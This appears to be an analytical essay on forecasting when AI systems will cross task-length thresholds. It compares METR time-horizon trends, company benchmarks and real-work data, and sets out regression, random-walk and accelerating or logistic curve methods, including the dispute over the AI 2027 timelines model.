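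Companies also set thresholds in words. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could meet it even though more than half of the successes of OpenAI's agents on four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year. Google has thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it, and according to FutureSearch (2026), the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both as not reached.

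For now, a growth threshold, such as Cotra's 20 to 30% a year or the one the economist William Nordhaus uses in his tests for an economic singularity, is better for confirming that a transformation has happened than for predicting one. It is the hardest threshold to dispute once the economy has met it, but also the hardest to forecast from its own trend. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, and that rate has not been climbing. If it started to double every ten years, it would reach 20% in 27 years and 30% in 33, but nothing in recent data supports that assumption.

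### Capability, deployment and effect

Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from operational deployment and societal transformation. A time horizon measures capability. The share of pull requests that agents handle measures deployment inside one company, and economic growth measures an effect on society.

Delays in deployment can easily move the forecast date more than any disagreement about task length. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a five-year adoption delay moves the date as much as raising the task-length threshold about 100,000-fold. So it is better to forecast the capability first and add the delay separately. Raising the capability threshold to allow for slow adoption would wrongly imply that companies and regulators move faster whenever AI improves faster.

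Sarma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because the survey asked respondents to consider whether full automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Much of the 69-year gap must come from something else, perhaps from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The same experts can give very different dates for two descriptions of capability that sound nearly equivalent.

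### Testing the benchmark against real work

Forecasters usually justify a threshold in hours by the work people do in that time. OpenAI's September 2026 report has some of the best evidence on whether benchmark hours match working hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

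In its November update, OpenAI estimated that the success rate of agents working alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the type of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes for October. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is 18 times as long. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, but this requires extending it far below the shortest tasks in either group.

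Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting a lower figure upward, and reads Google's data as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. He finds that the horizons implied by the companies' benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which puts them at roughly nine hours and six hours. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by more than 100 times.

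He estimates his benchmark figures by converting ECI scores at five points per doubling. His figure of nine hours is more than double the four hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview. An error in the conversion would change the 33-fold gap by the same factor.

Naam's adjustment for OpenAI accounts for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Impossible requests have an especially large effect at high success rates. If 10% of requests were impossible, agents that completed 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks would have completed 51% of the possible ones. Applying the same correction to the longer tasks raises the 80% horizon in the calculation above from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so we could infer very little about an agent's ability from a low 80% horizon.

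The human times also differ, because METR's contractors are new to each project and OpenAI's researchers may know the code well. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but argues that it can't fully explain the gaps. He is right, though dividing the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by ten leaves gaps of only three- to fourfold. That is about two doublings, or six to seven months of progress at the recent pace. The comparison is also inexact, because OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take people instead of timing them.

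The two sets also contain different kinds of work. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company whose researchers mostly asked for monitoring would appear to have far better agents than one whose researchers mostly asked for infrastructure, even if both used the same model. Some of the 33-fold gap therefore comes from differences in how people time and choose tasks. The rest is probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks, but no one can separate the two effects using the published data.

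### A constant gap or a growing one

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would be easy to correct for. If benchmark horizons are always 33 times too long, the real-work horizon reaches any given threshold 5.0 doublings later, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. With a 41-fold gap, the delay is 19 months. A forecaster should add this delay only if the threshold refers to hours of real work. Someone who sets the threshold at a one-year horizon on METR's scale because benchmark tasks are too tidy has already allowed for at least part of the gap, and adding 18 months would count that part twice.

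A growing gap is more serious, because the benchmark would then give the wrong doubling time as well as the wrong level. If benchmark horizons double every *D*₁ months and real-work horizons every *D*₂ months, where *D*₂ is longer, the gap itself doubles every

1 / (1/*D*₁ − 1/*D*₂) months.

Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Google has published data for only one period, so we can't tell whether its gap is growing.

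OpenAI's published rates support him more at 80% success than at 50%. Repeating the two-point calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes, so it doubled about every five months up to October. With benchmark horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would take about 13 months to double. But the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. If the curve holds for tasks that short, agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

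That last figure is very sensitive to small errors. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the March 80% horizon would have been under nine minutes and the 80% doubling time about eight months. The 50% doubling time would have changed only from 5.0 to 4.3 months. A classifier judging success on real work could easily be off by one percentage point.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also create a false trend. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and researchers give them equal numbers of each, for an overall success rate of 52.5%. If both rates then rise by ten points but coding grows to four fifths of the requests, the overall rate falls to 46%. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which could hide progress in this way. The overall rate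 could also overstate progress, because people learn which jobs agents do well and may stop giving them the others. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned such choices may explain part of the improvement since March. Giving each new model the same fixed sample of real tasks would remove this problem.

The forecast depends heavily on the answer. Going from 16 minutes to a month of real work at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings. AI would get there in mid-2029 at the benchmark's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, in late 2032 at eight months, and in 2041 at 19 months. The evidence so far suggests the gap is growing slowly at 50% success, but the rate at 80% is close to unknown, so a forecaster who needs reliable AI should allow for all three dates.

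AI may also change research well before it can reliably do a month of real work. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation in which METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, short real-work horizons are already enough to speed up research when people break projects into small pieces and check the results. A threshold of one month without human help would then come too late to mark when AI began to speed up its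 own development, though it could still mark when people were no longer needed.

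## From a trend line to a range of crossing dates

Once a forecaster has an indicator and a threshold, they can calculate a crossing date with a few lines of arithmetic. Deciding how far to trust that date takes longer, because errors in the latest measurement, the slope and the threshold all affect it, as do developments in AI in the meantime.

### Fitting the line

The forecaster first lists the models that set a record when they came out, because a cheaper, weaker model that appears later reveals little about how far the best ones have got. The next step is to take the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon, *y*, and fit a line to it against the release date, *x*, in months. The least-squares slope is

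*μ* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. The slope is in doublings per month, and 1/*μ* is the doubling time.

Four models from Lee's list are enough to fit a trend line. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 21, 29 and 35 months after it. Their time horizons were 4 minutes, 40 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours, and the base-2 logarithms of those horizons in minutes are 2.00, 5.32, 7.49 and 9.49. The fitted slope is 0.207 doublings a month, or a doubling time of 4.8 months. Without GPT-4, the doubling time is 3.4 months.

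The time until the trend reaches a threshold is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. With the press figures for GPT-6 Astra (40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months), a work month is 2.06 doublings away, or about 7 months, and a work year is 5.64 doublings away, or about 20 months. These times give the April 2027 and May 2028 dates in the earlier table of thresholds, which assume that growth stays exponential.

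The 40-hour starting point is uncertain. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, which puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd worked out that range from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it isn't a METR measurement. Starting from 30 hours instead of 40 delays both dates by six weeks.

The crossing date also depends on whether the forecast starts from the latest model or from the trend line. The four-model line reaches only 22 hours by September 2026, so a 40-hour model would be nearly a doubling above it. With that line's slope of 0.207, the forecast crosses one month in July 2027 if it starts from the 40-hour model and in November if it follows the line. A forecaster should start from the model if they think GPT-6 Astra's lead over the line is a lasting advance, and follow the line if they think the lead is a fluke of measurement.

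Fitting only record-setters makes the line slightly too high, because a model is more likely to count as a record if METR happens to overestimate its horizon than if METR underestimates it. Records also arrive at intervals. If a new one comes every three months, the first model past the threshold will appear, on average, about six weeks after the line crosses it.

### Choosing the fitting window

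In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table applies each to the same starting point, 40 hours in early September 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Crosses one month | Crosses one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | May 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |

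The choice of window moves the one-month crossing date by seven months and the one-year crossing date by 20 months. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the central estimates for the other two periods. A confidence interval for a slope assumes a particular window, so a forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out the effect of choosing the window, which matters most.

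Trends fitted to shorter windows reflect recent changes sooner but rely on fewer models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days within 2024 and 135 days within 2025 up to then, compared with roughly 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days, shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures for those years. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that explains only part of the difference, because the old tasks gave 109 days.

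Switching to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. For a threshold of one year, that change alone makes the crossing date more than six months earlier. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, though METR had not remeasured the models from before 2023.

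### Where the errors come from

If the slope is known independently, an error in the latest measurement shifts every crossing date by the same number of months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks ran from about half the central estimate to 2.3 times it. If the same factors apply to the 40-hour figure, the crossing dates for both the one-month and one-year thresholds could be about four months earlier or three months later than projected.

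Usually the slope isn't independent, because the forecaster has used the same measurement to estimate it. Opus 4.6 is an extreme example, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around its estimate of 12. Take the simplest possible trend, a line from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6, and extend it to one month:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time from GPT-4 | Crosses one month |
|---|---|---|
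| 5 hours | 5.6 months | June 2028 |
| 12 hours | 4.7 months | July 2027 |
| 66 hours | 3.5 months | June 2026 |

A low reading for the last model leaves more doublings to go and lengthens the estimated doubling time, and both effects delay the crossing date. Uncertainty in this one measurement spreads the crossing dates over two years. Fitting the line to more models reduces the problem, but the last point always has a strong effect on the slope.

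An error in the slope shifts the crossing date more when the threshold is further away. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time makes the date of the one-month crossing uncertain by just under four months and the date of the one-year crossing uncertain by ten months.

The crossing date also depends on what AI developers do between now and then. A new training method could add a doubling that past data didn't predict, or a delayed data center could remove one. Such shocks would leave the date uncertain even if the forecaster knew today's horizon and the average pace perfectly. The threshold is also uncertain, and collecting more horizon measurements won't reduce that uncertainty because it doesn't come from the fit.

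### Why a confidence band is too narrow

Statistical software will draw a confidence band around a fitted line, and it is tempting to read a range of crossing dates off the band's edges. The band is a confidence interval for the underlying line. If *e* is the typical distance of models from the line and *n* is the number of models, the standard error of the line at a future date *x*₀ is

*e* × √(1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²).

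For the next single model, the formula needs an extra 1 inside the root.

Suppose 11 record-setting models came out at equal intervals over 32 months, with a typical scatter of half a doubling around the trend line. A year after the last release, the standard error is 0.44 doublings for the line itself and 0.67 for a prediction of a single new model. At 3.6 months per doubling, these are errors of 1.6 and 2.4 months.

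Even the larger figure is too small if surprises have lasting effects on progress. The regression treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others. If one model comes out a doubling above the line, the regression predicts that the next will be back on it. But after OpenAI showed that training models to reason at length worked, other companies did it too, and later models built on it.

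METR computes its interval for the doubling time by resampling its task families, tasks and runs. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to use, but not how differently AI development might have gone.

### A random walk with drift

A better model for lasting surprises is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared it with the regression on the costs of dozens of technologies. In the regression, the logarithm of cost at time *t* is

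*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ + *μt* + noise(*t*),

and in the random walk it is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + noise(*t*).

The drift *μ* is the average change per step, estimated as the total change divided by the number of steps. In the random walk, each step begins where the last one ended, so a surprise shifts the series permanently and the forecast starts from the latest value instead of the trend line.

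If *s* is the typical size of the noise in one step and *N* is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* steps ahead is

*s*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*N*).

The *τ* comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out, so the error they cause grows with the square root of time. The *τ*²/*N* comes from the error in the drift, which doesn't cancel. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction because *s* also has to be estimated, which matters when there are few data.)

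A random walk with monthly shocks of 0.3 doublings, observed for 32 months, typically scatters by about half a doubling around a fitted line, so its history would look as bumpy as the one above. Its forecast error a year ahead is 1.2 doublings, or 4.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling, which is almost three times the standard error of the regression line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date and comparing them with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts.

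However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple walk predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by correlating the shocks, so that a good year tends to be followed by another. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at the longest ranges, though they had much less data there.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic range can be. The price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years of data, but the forecast still gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

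Adding a second variable may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this approach with Wright's law, which links costs to cumulative production rather than to time. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

Farmer and Lafond also found that their forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window they reported in detail. If AI progress behaved like the technology costs they studied, METR's 197-day estimate, which uses data since 2019, would be the best of its three. But a long history helps only if the underlying pace has stayed the same, and the argument for the shorter windows is that the pace of AI progress changed around 2024.

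The tests may overstate how accurate trend forecasts are, because Farmer and Lafond looked at each technology's whole record before deciding whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that weren't clearly doing so. One was nuclear power, whose costs generally rose two- or threefold after the first commercial plants. Someone forecasting in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out. A forecaster who uses AI's time horizon is likewise using a series that was chosen because it has been rising.

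### The distribution of crossing dates

The random walk gives a range of values for each date. To turn it into a range of dates for one value, we need the first time the walk reaches the threshold. When the steps are small and frequent, that time follows what statisticians call the inverse Gaussian distribution. For a threshold *d* doublings away, its density is

*f*(*t*) = *d* / (*s*√(2π*t*³)) × exp(−(*d* − *μt*)² / (2*s*²*t*)),

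with

mean = *d*/*μ* and variance = *d* × *s*²/*μ*³.

For the one-month threshold, *d* is 2.06 and *μ* is 0.278 doublings per month (1/3.6). If *s* is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the mean crossing time is 7.4 months and the standard deviation is 2.9. There is a 10% chance of crossing within 4.2 months, a 50% chance within 6.9 and a 90% chance within 11.3. Counted from early September 2026, the 80% range is January to August 2027, with a median at the end of March.

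The late side of that range is longer than the early side because the time to crossing is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number gained per month. Gaining 0.1 doublings a month more than expected makes the horizon cross two months early, while gaining 0.1 less makes it cross more than four months late. The mean is later than the median for the same reason, so a forecaster should say whether a published date is the mean or the median.

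For the one-year threshold, the mean is 20.3 months and the standard deviation is 4.9. The distance is 2.7 times as long, but the standard deviation is only 1.7 times as large because good and bad months have more time to cancel out.

Data on other technologies suggest that 0.3 is on the low side for *s*. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. The natural logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, with yearly noise of 0.24, about half the drift. If AI's time horizon had the same ratio of noise to drift, *s* would be 0.46 and the standard deviation for the one-month threshold would be 4.5 months. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, had noise about as large as its drift. At that ratio, the standard deviation would be over nine months, longer than the expected wait. These data are yearly costs, however, and nobody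 has shown that benchmark horizons behave the same way.

One feature of the model has the opposite effect. With these values, the walk goes down in about 18% of months, whereas a real record can't fall and would stay the same in a bad month.

### When the pace is uncertain too

The formula assumes *μ* is known. Under the random walk, the standard error of the drift is *s*/√*N*, which is 0.053 for 32 months of data and monthly shocks of 0.3. With a central estimate of 0.278, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.6 to 5.7 months, even if the model is exactly right and the pace never changes.

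A forecaster who can't choose among METR's three windows could give each a one-third chance. The total variance is then the average variance within the three cases plus the variance between their means. With *s* still at 0.3, the results are:

| Threshold | Pace fixed at 3.6 months | Equal weight on METR's three paces |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.4 months, standard deviation 2.9 | 9.4 months, standard deviation 5.7 |
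| One year | 20.3 months, standard deviation 4.9 | 25.7 months, standard deviation 11.4 |

Shocks still account for most of the variance for the one-month threshold, but uncertainty about the pace accounts for slightly more than half for the one-year threshold. So better measurements of the trend would improve a distant forecast more than a near one.

Slow paces have an outsized effect on the average wait, which can be infinite if the forecaster thinks the pace might be close to zero or negative. This is another reason to publish the median and the probability of crossing by a given year.

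### Extrapolating a capability index to 2028

Forecasters can also extend indicators other than time horizons in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated a capability index and then translated the result into task length. The index uses the same method as the ECI but a different scale, and it is based on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among record-setting models, the score rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extending that trend for three years put it at about 4.4 in October 2028.

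To give this number a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the scores of models that METR had tested and the logarithms of their 50% horizons. The line accounts for 85% of the variation and gives

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58).

It puts GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours, between the 2 hours 18 minutes METR measured on its old tasks and the 3 hours 34 minutes on its new ones. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

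The 17 weeks are probably calendar weeks of 168 hours each. That makes 2,856 hours, or about 1.4 years of work at 40 hours a week, rather than four months. The main text doesn't define a week, but the published limits fit this reading. Starting from GPT-5's score and adding three years of gains at 0.45 or 0.67 a year gives 440 or about 5,000 hours. Dividing these by 168 gives 2.6 and 30 weeks, exactly the published limits. At 40 hours a week, the range is 11 weeks to two and a half years of work.

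The central figure of 17 calendar weeks doesn't quite fit the limits. The same calculation at 0.55 a year gives a score of 4.3 and a horizon of about 8 weeks, whereas a horizon of 17 weeks requires a score of 4.5. The scores differ by only 0.2, but that roughly doubles the task length because the conversion is exponential.

Because the slope alone reproduces both limits, the interval also leaves out every other source of error. It doesn't account for errors in GPT-5's score, future shocks, or errors in the conversion, which Ho and colleagues fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most and then applied to horizons of thousands of hours. They call the extrapolation naive and note that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, while AI's help with AI research could speed it up.

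Their trend can also be converted to a crossing date. A horizon of 2,000 hours corresponds to a score of 4.41, which AI would reach in late 2028 at the central slope, in mid-2028 at the upper limit and in late 2029 at the lower limit. The press figures for GPT-6 Astra gave May 2028 for the same threshold. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to convert their index to hours.

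## Constant, rising or falling growth: choosing the curve

Most of the crossing dates given so far assume that the doubling time stays constant. A forecaster who expects AI progress to speed up or slow down needs a different curve. The choice hardly matters for a threshold a few months away, but for a distant one the forecast can be two years, four years or never, depending on the curve.

### Formulas and reasons

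Under exponential growth, the horizon after a time *t* is *H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), and *n* doublings take *n* × *D*. The usual reason to expect exponential growth is that the inputs grow steadily. If companies multiply their computing power by the same factor every year, and each such increase multiplies the horizon by a constant factor, the horizon grows exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and extra computing power for the rest. On that estimate, if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.8 months.

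The simplest faster-than-exponential curve makes each doubling take a fixed fraction *r* of the time the last one took. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*),

and rearranging this gives

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − (1 − *r*)*t*/*D*)^(ln 2/ln *r*).

One reason to expect growth to speed up is that AI that speeds up AI research shortens the wait for better AI. Another comes from AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which argues that short tasks depend mostly on specialized knowledge, while long ones depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up a job and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. The length of the tasks AI can manage could then double faster even if research didn't speed up.

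With *r* above 1, the same formula describes slowing growth. Each doubling takes longer than the last, perhaps because chips, data or easy ideas are running short, but the horizon never stops rising. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, does level off. If its ceiling is *L*, the formula is

*H*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*. The proportional growth rate is *k*(1 − *H*/*L*), so it falls as the horizon approaches the ceiling. At the inflection point, *t*₀, the horizon is half the ceiling and the proportional growth rate is half what it was early on. After that, the number of hours gained each month also falls. An input running out or a method reaching its limit could produce this curve.

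The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 22 months | 32 months | 49 months |

A logistic curve with the same early pace crosses the one-year threshold after 26 months if its ceiling is 3,000 hours, and never crosses it if its ceiling is 1,000 hours.

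The accelerating curve reaches infinity after *D*/(1 − *r*) = 36 months, in September 2029, because the doubling times of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on never add up to more than 36 months. A month before that, the formula gives a horizon of about 340 million working years. METR could not measure such a horizon, because nobody could time people on a task that long.

The horizon scale is relative to people, so an AI that succeeds at 80% or more of the tasks people can do, however long they take, has an infinite 80% horizon without being infinitely capable. METR concluded in its 2025 paper that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon and that growth must therefore eventually become faster than exponential. But if an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon will be finite, though possibly enormous. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish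 when growth will speed up. AI Futures Project thinks the acceleration will be noticeable early but accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls the argument for eventual acceleration good but notes that there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be.

### Why early data fit every curve

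The curves in the table reach the one-month threshold of 167 hours less than a month apart. The logistic curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling gets there after 8.2 months, when the exponential would be at 192 hours, or 15% higher. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task length at eight hours would by itself lower 50% horizons by a similar amount, 10 to 15%.

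The same logistic curve reaches its inflection point after 16.5 months, at 500 hours, when the exponential would be at 960. It takes until then for the two curves to differ by about one doubling, which is roughly the uncertainty in METR's measurement of a single strong model. A forecaster would need measurements of several more models to be sure that growth had slowed, and so could identify an inflection point only after it had passed.

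In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. In the first, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, while in the second, the growth rate rose steadily. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

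Logistic ceilings are just as hard to estimate. *AI 2027* chose a ceiling of 2.0 for the logistic curve it fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. It put the best human performance at 1.5, so with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the human level. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, AI scores had already nearly reached it.

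*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests the problem more formally. The analysis uses item-response theory and lets AI ability follow one of four curves over time. Each is then scored on how well it predicts results left out of the fit. The scores were nearly equal, but the crossing dates were not:

| Curve | Average date for one month | Average date for 125 years |
|---|---|---|
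| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Steadily accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law, free to speed up or slow down | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are later than those calculated from GPT-6 Astra, partly because the data end with GPT-5.2. The spacing of the results also suggests that "one month" is a calendar month of about 730 hours, over four times METR's working month. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on an estimated date, but the data barely shifted that estimate from the date implied by the starting assumptions.

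A commenter objected that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier years poorly. Adding the older models barely changed the relative scores, but it revealed a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

titotal's main target was the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, only much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

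That curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. titotal reports that when a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, though the median was 2035. This happens because the accelerating curve completes the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes in 44 months, then reaches infinity one month later.

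The forecasters allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. Their "exponential" alternative also accelerated, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research. titotal concluded that much of what readers would attribute to the data came from the choice of curve, which the forecasters had done little to justify. Six curves that arguably fit the data, if the forecaster may exclude some points, gave answers from under a year to ten years, or never.

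AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker AI must have a much longer doubling time. By this rule, the AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and would take more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon.

This deals with the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends on *r*, which no one has measured. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tried to estimate it from his own experience of coding. He got 0.93 by comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and 0.7 by comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 51 months with a constant *r* of 0.93, and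 after 12 months with a constant *r* of 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92 for the next model, the AI Futures Model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing 0.92 to 1 in that model delays its forecast of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

The critique also exposed a bug in the code, which had AI making research about three times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, when Lifland had intended 1.9 times. Fixing that alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller changes, this fix moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but said it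 should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%, for conceptual reasons and not because of METR's recent results.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model must match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match. A close match is indeed weak evidence for a curve when so many other curves also fit. But the case for acceleration then rests on the conceptual arguments, so titotal was right that the forecast date reflected the forecasters' judgement more than METR's measurements.

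Later results haven't settled whether growth is accelerating. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 15 minutes. By May 2026, the longest was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Without the research speed-ups, *AI 2027*'s exponential curve would have reached 2 hours 18 minutes in that time, and its accelerating curve 3 hours 10 minutes. Actual progress was faster than both, but a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would also have produced the 4 hours, so the result supports a faster pace but not necessarily a rising one.

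### The sigmoid fits of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future.

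Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots, about 5 and 18 minutes, give the typical misses. The sigmoid has three parameters and the exponential two, but the scoring is a bigger problem. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, but Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizons themselves and scored both curves in those units. Predicting twice GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, whereas predicting 117 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137, an error of only 15%, adds 400. The last few models therefore determine the score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

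Ge and colleagues also proposed a more mechanistic model. It multiplies the ability of the basic language model by a boost from reasoning, the training method that OpenAI introduced with o1. Each factor follows its own sigmoid, with an estimated inflection point of November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. The history of aircraft speed records supports this view. Propellers and turbojets each levelled off, and something faster replaced them until nobody found it worthwhile to build the next replacement.

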